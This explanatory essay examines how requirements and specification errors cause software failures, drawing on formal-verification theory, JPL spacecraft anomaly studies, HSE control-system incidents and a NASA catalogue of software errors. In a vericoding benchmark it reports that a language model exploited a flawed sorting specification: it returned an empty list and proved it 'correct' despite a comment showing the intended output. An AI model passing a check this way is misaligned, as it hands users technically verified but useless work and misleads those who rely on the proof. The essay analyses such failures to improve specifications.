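# Requirements errors as a cause of software failure, and what they mean for code that AI writes and proves

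## How a program can be proved correct and still be wrong

A requirements error is a mistake in what people ask software to do, rather than in its code. A programmer can implement a mistaken requirement perfectly, and the software will still do the wrong thing. Many engineers hold that serious software failures come mostly from requirements errors, and only rarely from code that departs from its requirements. *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, makes the somewhat weaker claim that errors occur at least as often in specifications as in the programs that implement them, and that the most serious design errors are already there by the time anyone verifies the code. The article gives no data for this.

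AI has made this question more important in practice. Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that AI systems produce code faster than people can review it. One response is to have the AI also produce a mathematical proof, which a computer checks, that the code meets a precise statement of what it should do. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, imagine a future in which people write only the statement, and *Djinnlang* (2026) presents a programming language in which a language model inside the compiler supplies the implementation. If this works, the code will no longer depart from the statement, and the statement itself will become one of the main places where an error can remain.

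The value of such proofs depends on how many serious failures come from errors in what people asked for. Suppose these errors cause a share *q* of serious failures and, as a simplification, that each failure has a single cause. Perfect proofs of every program would then prevent at most a share 1 − *q* of serious failures. That limit is 90% if *q* is one tenth and 10% if *q* is nine tenths.

### From a need to a program

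Software starts with a need. Someone turns the need into a requirement, which is a statement of what must be true in the world once the system is in use. Someone then turns the requirement into a specification, which is a statement of how the software must behave at its boundary, precise enough to check code against. A programmer or an AI writes a program to meet the specification. Many engineers use "requirement" and "specification" for the same document, but many problems arise when the specification doesn't match the requirement.

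Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out the difference between requirements and specifications in a series of papers from 1992 onwards. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (1995) uses the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo's first requirement is that entries never exceed payments, which software cannot enforce directly. The software receives a signal when somebody inserts a coin and another when somebody pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. But it receives no signal when a visitor goes in, and it cannot make a visitor pay.

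Two facts about the turnstile close the gap. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so nobody enters without pushing first. And nobody can push the barrier while the lock is on. A specification can therefore leave entries out altogether and say, in effect, that the software must keep the barrier locked whenever the number of pushes has caught up with the number of coins. Pushes then never exceed coins, entries never exceed pushes, and so entries never exceed coins. (The argument also takes for granted that the lock acts before the next visitor can push, which is one more fact about the turnstile.)

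The facts matter here as much as the specification does. Jackson and Zave distinguish the two by grammatical mood. A requirement or a specification expresses a wish, while a fact about the turnstile holds whether or not anybody wishes it. Factual statements of this kind are called domain assumptions. Engineers take them to be true of the surroundings (sensors, physics, people), and the specification relies on them. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, which draws its definitions from Zave and Jackson's 1997 paper, describes them as covering the environment "without or in spite of the machine".

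Gunter, Gunter and colleagues (2000), in *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications*, a paper that Jackson and Zave co-wrote, condensed the scheme. Write *W* for the domain assumptions (*W* for "world"), *R* for the requirement, *S* for the specification and *P* for the program. Two things have to hold:

*W* ∧ *S* ⇒ *R*

*P* ⊨ *S*

The domain assumptions, *W*, and the specification must together imply the requirement, and the program must satisfy the specification. If both conditions hold and *W* is true, the system meets the zoo's requirement.

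A proof of the code covers only the second line. Proved code has a machine-checked proof that it meets a formal specification, which is an *S* written in a mathematical language that a computer can check. Such a proof assumes without proof that the specification, the surrounding code, the tools and the hardware are correct. The requirement and the domain assumptions need not appear in it.

In principle, engineers could prove the first line too. *What are requirements?*, a textbook chapter (Easterbrook, 2004), divides checking into four questions, and the first two are whether the two lines hold. If the statements are precise enough, both questions have objective answers that a machine could conceivably find, though Easterbrook adds that people usually check *W* ∧ *S* ⇒ *R* by hand, if at all. The other two questions are whether the engineers found all the relevant requirements and all the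 relevant facts about the domain. These are matters of judgement, on which two informed people can disagree. Logic can't settle them, because an implication remains valid when its premise is false. A proof that *W* and *S* imply *R* is still valid if *W* describes a turnstile that does not exist, and if *W* and *S* contradict each other, they imply any *R*.

The requirement can be wrong as well. Jackson and Zave's zoo does not want payments and entries to alternate, since that would inconvenience a teacher paying for a group of children. A developer who assumed that each visitor would pay and enter before the next one paid would have written a wrong *R*, and neither the specification nor the code would have revealed the mistake. Such mistakes are easy to make when requirements are stated in ordinary language. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For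 the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. An AI could adopt either reading and prove its program correct against it.

### Two valid proofs of wrong programs

Sorting a list of numbers is the standard teaching example for formal specification, partly because everybody knows what the answer should look like. A first attempt at specifying a sorting program *f* might be:

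for every list *l*, *f*(*l*) is in ascending order.

Now take the program that ignores its input and returns the empty list. An empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so it is in ascending order. That is the entire proof, it is valid, and the program has destroyed the user's data. What the specification lacks is a second condition:

for every list *l*, *f*(*l*) is in ascending order **and** is a permutation of *l*.

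*Sort*, a chapter of the textbook *Verified Functional Algorithms*, defines a "permutation" as an output that has the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. The quicksort *Case Study* in the tutorial for F\*, a language designed for proofs, deliberately starts with a weaker condition, that the output must contain every number in the input and no others. A program can meet that condition and still drop repeats, returning 1, 3 when given 3, 1, 3. *Week 9*, a set of course notes on specifications, gives the correct formal definition, but its English commentary wrongly says that a function returning the empty list would satisfy the permutation condition taken alone. That function satisfies it only when the input is empty, whereas a function that returns its input unchanged always does.

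The mistake also happens outside classrooms. Bursuc and colleagues gave language models a task with a formal specification that was meant to describe sorting a list and removing its duplicates. It required the output to be in order, and a number to be in the output exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the output. An empty output meets this condition, because for any number "it is in the output" and "it occurs once in the output" are both false, so the two sides agree. The model returned the empty list and proved it correct. Any ordered selection from the input without repeats would also have passed. A comment in the same file gave 0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123 as the expected output for a sample input, so a person could have read what was intended, but the proof checker ignores comments.

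*Sort* states that nobody can prove a specification to be the right one, and quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." It advises stating the specification in two different ways and proving the two equivalent. That builds some confidence, but in the chapter's own exercise both versions define "in ascending order", so their agreement would not reveal that the permutation condition was missing. Checking that the specification allows only one answer for each input would reveal the omission. In *Djinnlang*'s sorting example, the language model has to show that the result is deterministic, and a specification that required only ascending order would fail this test because many lists are in ascending order. However, a specification for sorting the input into descending order would pass even if the user wanted ascending order.

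The other way to fail needs no gap in the specification at all. Easterbrook takes an example from Jackson about reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing and is very dangerous in flight. Put into the letters of the model, with the wording slightly tightened, it runs:

- *R*: reverse thrust is available when the aircraft is moving on the runway, and at no other time.
- *S*: the software enables reverse thrust if and only if the wheel sensors are sending pulses.
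- *W*₁: the sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- *W*₂: the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

The software can't directly detect whether the aircraft is moving on the runway, so the engineers use pulses from the wheels. They take pulses to mean that the wheels are turning, and turning wheels to mean that the aircraft is moving on the ground. The requirement follows from these assumptions, and a program that meets *S* is easy to write and could be proved correct. But *W*₂ is false. An aircraft that touches down very lightly on a wet runway can be moving fast while its wheels fail to turn, and the software then blocks reverse thrust, as *S* requires, when the pilot needs it. Easterbrook connects the example with Lufthansa flight 2904, which overran the runway at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 and caught fire. Two people died. The four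 lines are simplified for teaching, and Easterbrook notes that several factors contributed to the accident, but the late deployment of reverse thrust and spoilers was a major one. The most likely explanation for the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is similar.

*R* had to be tightened because Easterbrook's wording permits reverse thrust "only when" the aircraft is rolling along the runway, but does not require it to be available then. Under a strict reading, software that never enabled reverse thrust would satisfy that wording, which is the same problem as in the empty-list example.

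A careful reader could find the gap in the sorting specification from the text alone, and a single test on a short list would expose it. The error in the wheel example is harder to find because somebody has to know about wet runways and think of them at the right time. Reading *S* more closely does not reveal it, and neither does testing the program against *S*, however thoroughly.

### Counting causes

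A fault is a defect, and a failure is the unwanted behaviour it can cause. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) set out what became a standard vocabulary. Under its definition, a service fails either because it does not comply with its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for, so the examples above count as failures. The paper reserves "error" for a bad internal state that lies between fault and failure, though most studies of software defects use the word more loosely. A fault can lie dormant, and many bad internal states never affect the program's external behaviour, so a program may contain many faults and seldom fail.

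A coding fault is a place where the program departs from its specification or breaks the rules of its language. The definition includes language rules because much software has no adequate written specification, yet a program that reads past the end of an array is still defective. An error in stated intent is a wrong or missing requirement, specification or domain assumption. Because of such an error, a program can meet its specification and still fail. Neither the program that returned the empty list nor the reverse-thrust software contains a coding fault.

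The percentage of problems attributed to each kind of fault depends on whether we count faults or accidents. Suppose a team records 100 faults over the life of a control system, of which 80 are coding faults and 20 are errors in stated intent. The system has two accidents, and investigators trace both to errors in stated intent. Those errors then make up 20% of the faults but account for 100% of the accidents.

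| What the team counts | Coding faults | Errors in stated intent | Share in stated intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded faults | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Severe faults only | 4 | 6 | 60% |
| Faults found after release | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| Accidents, by cause | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| All faults, with missing requirements filed as requests for new features | 80 | 8 | 9% |

All five rows describe the same software. In a real project, most of the severe faults could just as well be coding faults.

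Counting accidents rather than faults makes the largest difference. Fault counts give a misspelt message the same weight as a defect that destroys the system, and accident counts omit every fault that has not yet done harm. Accidents also tend to be few and to have several causes, as at Warsaw, so somebody has to decide which cause to record. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, which suits accident records because the cause they list is a judgment, sometimes based on little evidence.

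Projects may also differ in whether they report all their faults or only the severe ones, and the cut-off for severity is a matter of judgement. One team may grade a fault by the harm it did, another by the harm it could have done. A tally of mostly trivial faults doesn't directly support a claim about *serious* failures.

When a project starts recording faults affects what share of them are specification errors. Programmers remove many coding faults at their own desks, with the compiler's help, before anybody starts recording. Testers commonly derive their tests from the specification, and if the specification is wrong, the tests have the same error and the program passes. Specification errors can therefore survive until the software meets real equipment or real users. A record that begins at that point should show a larger share of them than one that begins with the first line of code,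 even if the project made exactly the same mistakes.

Last, a missing requirement may never be recorded as an error. If nobody wrote down that the turnstile must let a teacher pay for a whole class, the program violates no requirement when it turns the children away, and the zoo's complaint may well be filed as a feature request. In the invented project, 12 of the 20 errors in stated intent are of this kind, and leaving them out lowers the share from 20% to 9%. Easterbrook expects some missed requirements in nearly every specification. Requirements errors can also be overcounted. After an accident, an investigator can nearly always write a requirement that would have prevented it, and can therefore record a plain coding fault, such as the read past the end of an array, as a missing requirement that the software withstand bad input.

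## Voyager and Galileo: errors found while testing two spacecraft

Robyn Lutz worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds and flies planetary spacecraft for NASA, and used its records of software problems to find out where dangerous software errors come from. In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, Lutz (1993) examined 387 errors that engineers had found during integration and system testing, the late stage at which a project puts the parts together and tests the whole. The errors came from Voyager, a pair of spacecraft launched towards the outer planets in 1977, and Galileo, launched towards Jupiter in 1989.

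Of the 387 errors, 209 (87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo) were safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. Neither spacecraft carried a crew, so the danger was mainly to the mission.

### Three steps back from each error

Lutz began with the program fault, the defect in the software as the engineers documented it. She then identified the human error that had produced the fault, such as misreading an interface specification. Finally, she identified the flaw in the project's way of working that had made the human error likely, such as poor communication between systems engineers and software developers.

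Suppose a program reads a sensor too soon after switching it on and gets a meaningless number. The early reading is the program fault. The human error is the programmer's belief that the sensor is ready at once. The process flaw is that the hardware team knew about the warm-up time and never wrote it down. The same problem would be counted as a code defect in a tally of program faults and as a missing document in a tally of process flaws.

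Lutz sorted the safety-related program faults into four types:

- *Behavioural faults*: the function is present but does not do what the functional requirements demand. These accounted for 52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo.
- *Operating faults*: the software leaves out an operation it needs, often a check that incoming data are reasonable.
- *Conditional faults*: a condition or limit is wrong, nearly always because somebody gave it the wrong value.
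- *Interface faults*: the software interacts incorrectly with another part of the system.

The main human error behind behavioural, operating and conditional faults was a failure to recognise or understand the requirements. For interface faults, it was poor communication, far more often between a development team and other teams than within one team. The misunderstandings were often between software developers and systems engineers. These causes are not clear from the fault descriptions alone, which can suggest that most of the trouble was bad code, since a program with a behavioural fault departs from its requirements.

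At the last step, the most common flaw behind the interface faults was that the project had not adequately identified or understood its interfaces. Hardware behaviour went undocumented, and interface specifications either did not exist or did not reach the people who needed them, so the developers worked from false or incomplete assumptions about the domain. For the other faults, the most common flaw was that nobody had identified the requirement. Missing requirements contributed to nearly half of the safety-related errors that involved recognising requirements.

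The other 178 errors, which were not safety-related, came more often from the design phase, whereas the safety-related errors tended to start earlier, with inadequate requirements. Lutz linked safety-related functional faults to vague or unsystematic specifications more than twice as often as she did other functional faults. Of the conditional faults, 73% were safety-related, compared with 54% of all the errors. The wrong values in these faults often fed into control decisions, which may be why the faults were so dangerous.

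This contrast is the study's most useful evidence about serious failures. It supports the idea that the share of requirements errors rises with severity, and because the comparison is within the same two projects, differences between organisations can't explain it. The contrast may be biased, though, because engineers tend to investigate a dangerous error more thoroughly than a trivial one, and a longer investigation gives an analyst more chances to find a cause early in the project.

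### What a proof would have caught

"Requirements error" here covers both misunderstood requirements and missing ones. If a programmer misunderstands a correct written requirement, an attempt to prove the code against a correct formal specification would fail and expose the mistake. If nobody wrote the requirement down, the proof would succeed despite the error.

The missing requirements in Lutz's data belong to the second situation. Many of the remaining errors of recognition may belong to the first, and proofs could have prevented some of them. How many depends on who writes the formal specification. If the programmer who misunderstood the requirement also writes the specification, it will contain the same misunderstanding and the proof will still succeed.

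Operating faults are also hard to classify because a missing input check is a coding fault if the specification asked for the check, but a missing requirement if it did not. Lutz recommended writing such checks into the requirements, along with protection against overflow and rules for unexpected conditions. Lutz also recommended adding formal specifications to those in ordinary language, identifying hazards early, and having teams talk informally more often. Formal notation would help with imprecise wording, but less with a hardware fact that never reached the software team.

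### Limits of the 1993 data

Testers caught all of these errors on the ground, so none of the 209 was a failure in flight, and "safety-related" describes what an error could have done. The 209 show which dangerous errors were still present when the projects assembled their systems. If testing was good at finding requirements errors, the errors it missed could have had a quite different mix of causes.

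The records also begin only at integration testing, and starting that late tends by itself to raise the share of recorded errors that come from requirements and interfaces.

The study covers two projects at one laboratory, both of which ran new software on specially built hardware. Such projects have more undocumented interfaces than, for example, a payroll system. A single analyst classified the errors. Whether an error came from misunderstanding the requirement or from bad design is a matter of judgement, and we can't tell how often a second analyst would have disagreed.

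### Four ways in which requirements came to light

Ten years later, Lutz returned to the subject in *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, written with Inés Carmen Mikulski, a colleague at the laboratory. They examined two sets of anomaly reports. One was 326 reports from integration and system testing of the twin Mars Exploration Rovers, launched in 2003. The other was the 189 most critical reports from seven spacecraft already in flight, including Galileo, Cassini and Mars Polar Lander.

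Engineers file an anomaly report whenever the system does something they did not expect, even if the software turns out to be correct. For each report, Lutz and Mikulski recorded when the anomaly occurred, what triggered it, which part of the system the project changed in response, and what kind of change it made. Both classified every report and settled their disagreements by discussion. Neither worked on testing or operating the spacecraft.

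They were looking for "requirements discovery", meaning that somebody learned of a new requirement or something new about an existing one. It accounted for 65 of the 326 test reports and 25 of the 189 flight reports. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) enlarged the rover set to 463 reports, and the proportion fell slightly.

| What people discovered, and what the project did | Rover tests, first count | Rover tests, enlarged count | In flight, critical only |
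|---|---|---|---|
| A missing requirement; changed the software | 35 | 46 | 11 |
| An unexpected interaction; changed a procedure | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| A misunderstanding; changed the documentation | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| A misunderstanding; changed nothing | 22 | 26 | 4 |
| Total | 65 of 326 (20%) | 80 of 463 (17%) | 25 of 189 (13%) |

**Missing requirements that led to new software.** In the rover tests, most of the new requirements came from subtle dependencies between software components or between software and hardware, often involving timing. One test showed that a component had to wait at start-up until a motor had finished its first move, a requirement nobody had specified. In flight, a cloud of debris temporarily blinded one spacecraft, which then had trouble working out its position. The project added requirements for the software to handle similar events.

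Some interactions led to a new procedure. On one spacecraft, sending two streams of data at the same time caused a problem, so the operators adopted a rule to send one at a time and left the software alone. On another, the software performed a manoeuvre twice because somebody had loaded the manoeuvre too early into an area of memory that was in use. A new procedure is cheaper and less risky than changing flight software, but it relies on people to follow it every time. In the terms of the previous section, the project adds a domain assumption about its operators. Several of the anomalies in flight occurred because people had not followed procedures, and the 2004 article recommends changing the software instead.

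Rover testers assumed that certain heaters would stay off while the software changed modes. Another component was required to turn them on or off at that point, so the heaters did not behave as the testers expected. The software was right and the testers had misunderstood it, so the project corrected the design document.

The projects changed nothing in response to some misunderstandings, although an operator could easily make the same mistakes later with worse results. In one test, a tester sent commands to a unit that was switched off and expected the unit to reject them. The commands ran when the unit restarted, as the requirements said they should. One defect arose in flight because "deploy" meant closing an instrument cover and "stow" meant opening it.

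The software behaved as required in the last two groups, so these reports record neither a coding fault nor a missing software requirement. Without them, 38 of the 326 test reports (12%) and 18 of the 189 flight reports (10%) remain.

### Requirements that changed after launch

In a companion paper, *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski looked more closely at the same 189 reports from flight to learn how critical anomalies change the requirements of software already in space. They were surprised to find that the changes added new requirements and rarely corrected wrong ones.

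In 44 of the 189 reports, the flight software needed fixing. Eleven of these led to a new requirement, nine to a design change and 15 to a change in the code alone. The other nine included two repairs to earlier patches and five reports that the researchers could not yet classify. Even among the most critical anomalies, then, changes to the code alone were more common than new requirements.

Seven of the 11 new requirements dealt with rare events. In one case, both units in a redundant pair failed, which flooded a message queue and made the computer restart. The other four new requirements made the software compensate for hardware problems. One was needed because a damaged solar panel could not deploy as planned, and another because noise near an antenna corrupted sensor readings and caused needless resets.

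It is debatable how many of the 11 were requirements errors. A panel that breaks in space is a hardware failure, and the new requirement compensates for it in software, the only part of the spacecraft that engineers can still change. Lutz and Mikulski stress that the part engineers fixed was not always the part that had failed. The noise near the antenna is different, because the software relied on the readings being accurate and they were not. Three of the rare events led to overflows, which another analyst might have recorded as coding faults.

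The 15 changes to code are just as hard to interpret, because the record of what the project fixed does not establish what the underlying error was. One kind of change corrected a setting that the software had wrongly restored to "on" instead of "off", which looks like a plain coding fault. Another adjusted a timeout, the time a program waits before giving up. If the old value was wrong because somebody had misjudged how long a device takes to respond, the underlying error was a false domain assumption, even though the fix only changed a number in the code.

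Lutz and Mikulski doubted that better requirements work before launch could have prevented all these anomalies. They called the missing requirements "hard" because these involved subtle or unlikely combinations of events. They did think that studying hazards and failure scenarios more thoroughly would be worthwhile on such critical systems, since rare events led to seven of the 11.

### Why the later shares are lower

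In the 1993 study, most of the critical errors involved requirements or interfaces. In the 2003 study, requirements discovery accounted for a fifth of the test reports and an eighth of the flight reports. Much of the difference arises because the researchers counted different things.

The later totals cover every kind of surprise, including false alarms and problems unrelated to flight software. Of the 189 in-flight reports, 145 led to no change or to a change in something other than flight software. A fairer comparison counts only the reports that called for a fix to flight software. Among these, missing requirements account for 35 of 160 (22%) in the first rover count, 46 of 218 (21%) in the enlarged rover count and 11 of 44 (25%) in flight.

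Those shares are still well short of "most", and a good part of the remaining gap is probably due to a change in how misunderstandings were classified. The 1993 classification counted it as a requirements error when a programmer misunderstood an existing requirement and wrote the wrong code. The later categories cover missing requirements and confusion among testers and operators, but not confusion among programmers. If a programmer misread a requirement and then corrected the code, the report would most likely be classified as an ordinary code or design fix.

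The figures match more closely for missing requirements alone. The 1993 "nearly half" is a share only of the errors in recognising requirements. If those errors made up, for illustration, 60% of the safety-related errors, then missing requirements played a part in just under 30% of the total, not far from the later 21% to 25%.

Lutz and Mikulski offer another explanation for the reports from flight, that testing had already removed most of the requirements errors. This fits the finding that the new requirements were all additions rather than corrections. But the explanation can't account for the rover figures, which come from the same stage of testing as the 1993 data. The rover reports also mix trivial anomalies with serious ones, because most had no severity rating. If requirements errors are more common among dangerous faults, this mixing would lower the share of requirements errors. The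 laboratory may also have become better at writing requirements between Galileo and the rovers, though neither study was designed to test that.

### Lockheed Martin's 130 root causes

Engineers at Lockheed Martin, which has built several of NASA's planetary spacecraft, came to a view much like Lutz's by a looser method. *Is Software Broken?* (Jolly, 2013), an article in NASA's *ASK Magazine*, describes a company workshop on why spacecraft software kept running late and over budget. Software and systems engineers studied data from several recent projects and wrote possible causes on sticky notes. They expected to reduce the notes to about half a dozen underlying causes but ended up with around 130, and a second session months later did not shorten the list much.

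Jolly reports that most of the 130 came from a poor understanding of the requirements and design of a function or an interface, not from coding errors. Interfaces were the recurring problem. Their requirements were missing or wrong, one side changed without the other, and engineers discovered the mismatch late. Jolly attributes this partly to software now connecting to nearly everything on a spacecraft, and partly to software often being the only thing engineers can still change shortly before launch. During tests of the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, engineers found a hardware fault that could have cut off the spacecraft's power. They had no time to replace the electronics, so they wrote extra software to detect the fault and recover from it. A record of software changes could list this as a late requirement, although the original defect was in a chip.

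The same spacecraft had more than 125,000 adjustable parameters, and a wrong value in any of more than 20,000 of them could have lost the mission. Lutz's conditional faults were mostly similar wrong values. A proof of the code may take such values as given, in which case somebody still has to check them against the real hardware.

The workshop is weaker evidence than the anomaly studies. It looked for causes of delay and cost, which may differ from the causes of failure, and the article gives no breakdown of the 130. The participants never agreed on a short list, so the emphasis on interfaces comes from a pattern Jolly and several colleagues noticed afterwards. Jolly also knew many of the software engineers personally and could not accept that their processes were broken.

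## Two collections of incidents: British control systems and aerospace software

The spacecraft records mostly describe problems that engineers found in time to fix. Two other collections trace incidents that had already happened to their causes. *Out of control* (2003), a booklet from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), covers 34 incidents involving control systems, the equipment that operates machinery and industrial plant. *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, by Prokop at NASA, classifies 55 software incidents from 1962 to 2023.

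### The 34 British incidents

HSE gave each incident a primary cause and grouped these causes by the stage in the system's life at which they arose. Brazendale (1995), in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector*, an HSE conference paper, gives the shares to one decimal place, and the number of incidents in each group follows from them. ("Commissioning" means bringing a newly installed system into service.)

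| Stage at which the primary cause arose | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44.1% |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 20.6% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 14.7% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 14.7% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 5.9% |

Inadequate specification accounted for 15 of the 34 incidents, the largest group but not a majority. Brazendale nevertheless takes the analysis to suggest that "most" control system failures may have their root cause in an inadequate specification, while warning that the sample is too small for the result to be statistically significant. The 34 are not a random sample of all such incidents, but even if they were, sampling error alone would leave the true share anywhere from about 29% to 61%.

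The figures also predate the current edition. HSE first published the analysis in 1995 and left it unchanged in 2003, when it revised the references and some of the guidance. HSE says the findings still apply. By 2003 a successor covering more incidents was under discussion, and Bowell, Cleland and Emmet (2002) had set out a plan for the research behind it in *Learning from incidents involving electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*.

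### A missing connection at a chemical plant

The booklet describes 12 of the incidents at length and summarises the other 22. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004), the 12 include a fatal crushing, an amputation, a microwave injury, an acid spill and a drilling rig that began to list.

Brazendale reprints one case in full. At a computer-controlled chemical plant, a gas valve on a reactor opened when it should have stayed shut. The waste gas line ruptured and released noxious gas. Investigators found that neither the program nor an operator had sent a command to open the valve, and that the valve worked correctly. They then examined the electronic cards that passed commands from the control system to the plant.

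The cards shared a set of wires, and each was supposed to respond only to commands carrying its own address. The installers should have connected an input on this valve's card to ground, but nobody had, so the card did not have a unique address and acted on commands meant for a different card. The fault affected two valves and had been present since the system entered service six years earlier, but only a particular combination of plant conditions revealed it.

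A proof of the control program would not have prevented this, because the program sent the right commands. The error was in the domain assumption that each card responds only to its own address. HSE classed the incident under installation and commissioning. It also listed two contributory factors: an inspection before delivery had overlooked the missing connection, and the designers had questionably let a safety-related system depend on a single bit. An analyst who thought the design decision mattered more would have classed the incident under "design and implementation", which would have halved the number of incidents in the installation group.

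### What the 44% consists of

"Specification" covers two different mistakes. Brazendale explains that in some incidents nobody had analysed the hazards of the equipment thoroughly enough, while in others nobody had worked out what the specification needed to include about a critical failure of the control system itself.

Jones's earlier HSE paper, *Computers in Chemical Plant*, reported on an early group of the incidents while HSE was still preparing *Out of control*. Just over 10% of causes were poor specification of the system's functions, where people had failed to recognise a hazard. More than 30% were poor "safety integrity", meaning a lack of back-up and safety devices. Together these roughly match the later figure of 44%. In the same proportions, about four of the 15 specification incidents would involve poorly specified functions and about eleven would involve poor safety integrity.

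This division is approximate. Jones gives only lower bounds, and the early group can't have been the same 34 incidents classified the same way. More than 15% of the early group falls under maintenance alone, whereas operation and maintenance together make up 14.7% of the final count.

Either mistake could occur in the specification for a storage tank whose controller stops a pump when a sensor reads "full". If the specification gives the wrong level for "full", it describes the function wrongly. If it gives the right level but includes no way to stop the pump when the sensor jams, the protection is inadequate. Both are errors in stated intent, because nobody asked for what the tank needed. But the usual remedy for a jammed sensor is a second sensor or an overflow pipe, and the control program might not change. The HSE figure just above 10% is therefore the relevant one for the claim that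 software fails because people told it to do the wrong thing.

### How much of it was software

HSE studied control systems, which can be electromechanical, electronic or programmable. Jones's early group came from reports on computerised systems, but even there the causes include components with inadequate ratings, poor workmanship and incorrectly reassembled parts. Neither Jones nor Brazendale gives the number of incidents in which a program was at fault.

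The table lists only five of the 34 incidents under "design and implementation", so at most five had a coding fault in the original program as their primary cause. The number may be lower, because some of the five may have been hardware faults. The seven incidents attributed to changes after commissioning may include more coding faults, since some of those changes may have been to the program.

An American accident shows how little we can tell about the type of error from the stage. It is not one of the 34, but Johnson and Bowell's *Using Software Development Standards to Analyse Accidents* tries out investigation methods on it that HSE had commissioned. A mechanic was clearing frozen gravel from a mill controlled by a small industrial computer. The mill stopped because a faulty circuit breaker had cut the power, and the mechanic went back inside without turning off the switches. An electrician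 working on the breaker then restored the power, and the mill started and killed the mechanic. About three months earlier, a change to the computer's program had unintentionally allowed machinery to restart by itself after a power cut if its switches were still on.

In HSE's scheme, this would probably count as a change after commissioning. As with Lutz's missing input checks, the error was a coding fault only if somebody had required the machinery to stay off after a power cut. Johnson and Bowell also point to causes outside the computer, mainly that nobody had locked out the mill's power before the repair. Their methods let an investigator record several causes for one accident.

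Errors in stated intent could therefore make up more than 44% of the British incidents, if some of the later changes also lacked a requirement. Their share of the incidents that involved software could be below 44%. The published shares don't show whether either is true.

### The 55 incidents in the NASA study

Unlike the British collection, Prokop's is specifically about software. Over two years, two NASA teams searched mission archives, accident reports, books, journals and websites, and kept every qualifying case for which they found credible documents. An incident qualified if software behaved unexpectedly and, in hindsight, writing it differently might have prevented that. The incident also had to result in a death, a lost mission, a loss of time or money, or a significant close call. Of the 55 incidents, 49 are in aerospace, and the other six are well-known medical and commercial cases.

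The study classifies how each failure showed itself and where in the software it originated, but not its root cause. Prokop notes that one could argue that the software did exactly what it was programmed to do in all 55 cases, and leaves for later research the question of why people programmed it that way.

In 47 incidents (85%), the software produced wrong output, and in the other eight it stopped responding. Designers can use a simple timer to detect a computer that has stopped responding, but detecting a wrong command takes a person or a second system able to determine the correct one. Prokop judged that restarting the computer would have cleared only four of the 55 problems.

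Three further yes-or-no questions bear more directly on requirements. Could additional code have prevented the problem? If so, could the project team have foreseen the need for it with reasonable effort? Was the problem an ordinary programming error, such as a typing mistake or a fault in how simultaneous tasks share a computer? Counting the answers in the study's table of incidents gives the following totals.

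| How the study classifies the incident | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing code, reasonably foreseeable | 13 | 24% |
| Missing code, not reasonably foreseeable | 9 | 16% |
| Ordinary programming error | 10 | 18% |
| None of these | 24 | 44% |

The rows add up to 56 rather than 55 because a 2020 outage at Amazon Web Services counts as both missing code and a programming error. The paper gives the share of programming errors as 16% in its abstract but 18% in its results and conclusions. The count, ten of 55, matches the 18% figure.

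None of the 55 incidents resulted from a problem with a compiler, operating system, programming language or development tool. This is somewhat reassuring about the tools that proofs assume are correct, but zero cases in a sample of 55 is still consistent with a true share as high as 5%.

Of the 24 incidents in the last row, six began with a wrong command from an operator, six with wrong data and one with unexpected sensor input. The remaining 11 originated in the code or its logic. They include a ground program that failed to close a valve before a rocket launch in 2000 and a spacecraft that ran the wrong code for its return from orbit in 1988. Some of the 11 may well be coding faults. If all of them were, and the ten programming errors were too, coding faults would account for 21 of the 55 incidents, or 38%. But some of the ten are doubtful. One is a missing decimal point in a data file,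 which a proof of the code might never have covered.

The choice of cases also affects the result. Programming errors account for six of the 49 aerospace incidents (12%) and four of the six famous medical and commercial ones. Including those six raises the overall share from 12% to 18%.

Severity gives no clear answer either, because the result depends on whether one counts incidents or deaths. Of the seven fatal incidents, three were programming errors, two involved missing code and two were neither. But missing code accounts for most of the deaths, since 346 of the 403 deaths in the table occurred in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which the study treats as one incident of missing code.

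### The F-22 and the date line

Prokop doubts that the 40% of incidents involving missing code should be counted as requirements errors, because requirements in practice are far less detailed than they would have to be to avert many of these errors. The example is the first deployment of the F-22 fighter in 2007, when crossing the international date line crashed its computer systems and the aircraft lost navigation and communication. It is unclear whether somebody should have written a requirement that calculations take the date line into account, or whether it would have been better to find the problem by testing the aircraft under the conditions in which it would fly.

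Prokop leaves the question open. The answer depends partly on how general the existing requirements were. A requirement that navigation work at every longitude implicitly covers the date line. If the F-22 had such a requirement and a matching specification, the crash was due to a coding fault, even though the fix added code. Anybody trying to prove the program correct would then have had to deal with the jump in longitude from 180° east to 180° west, even if they had not thought of it beforehand. If the specification covered only the places where the aircraft had already flown, the proof could have succeeded and the computers would still have crashed.

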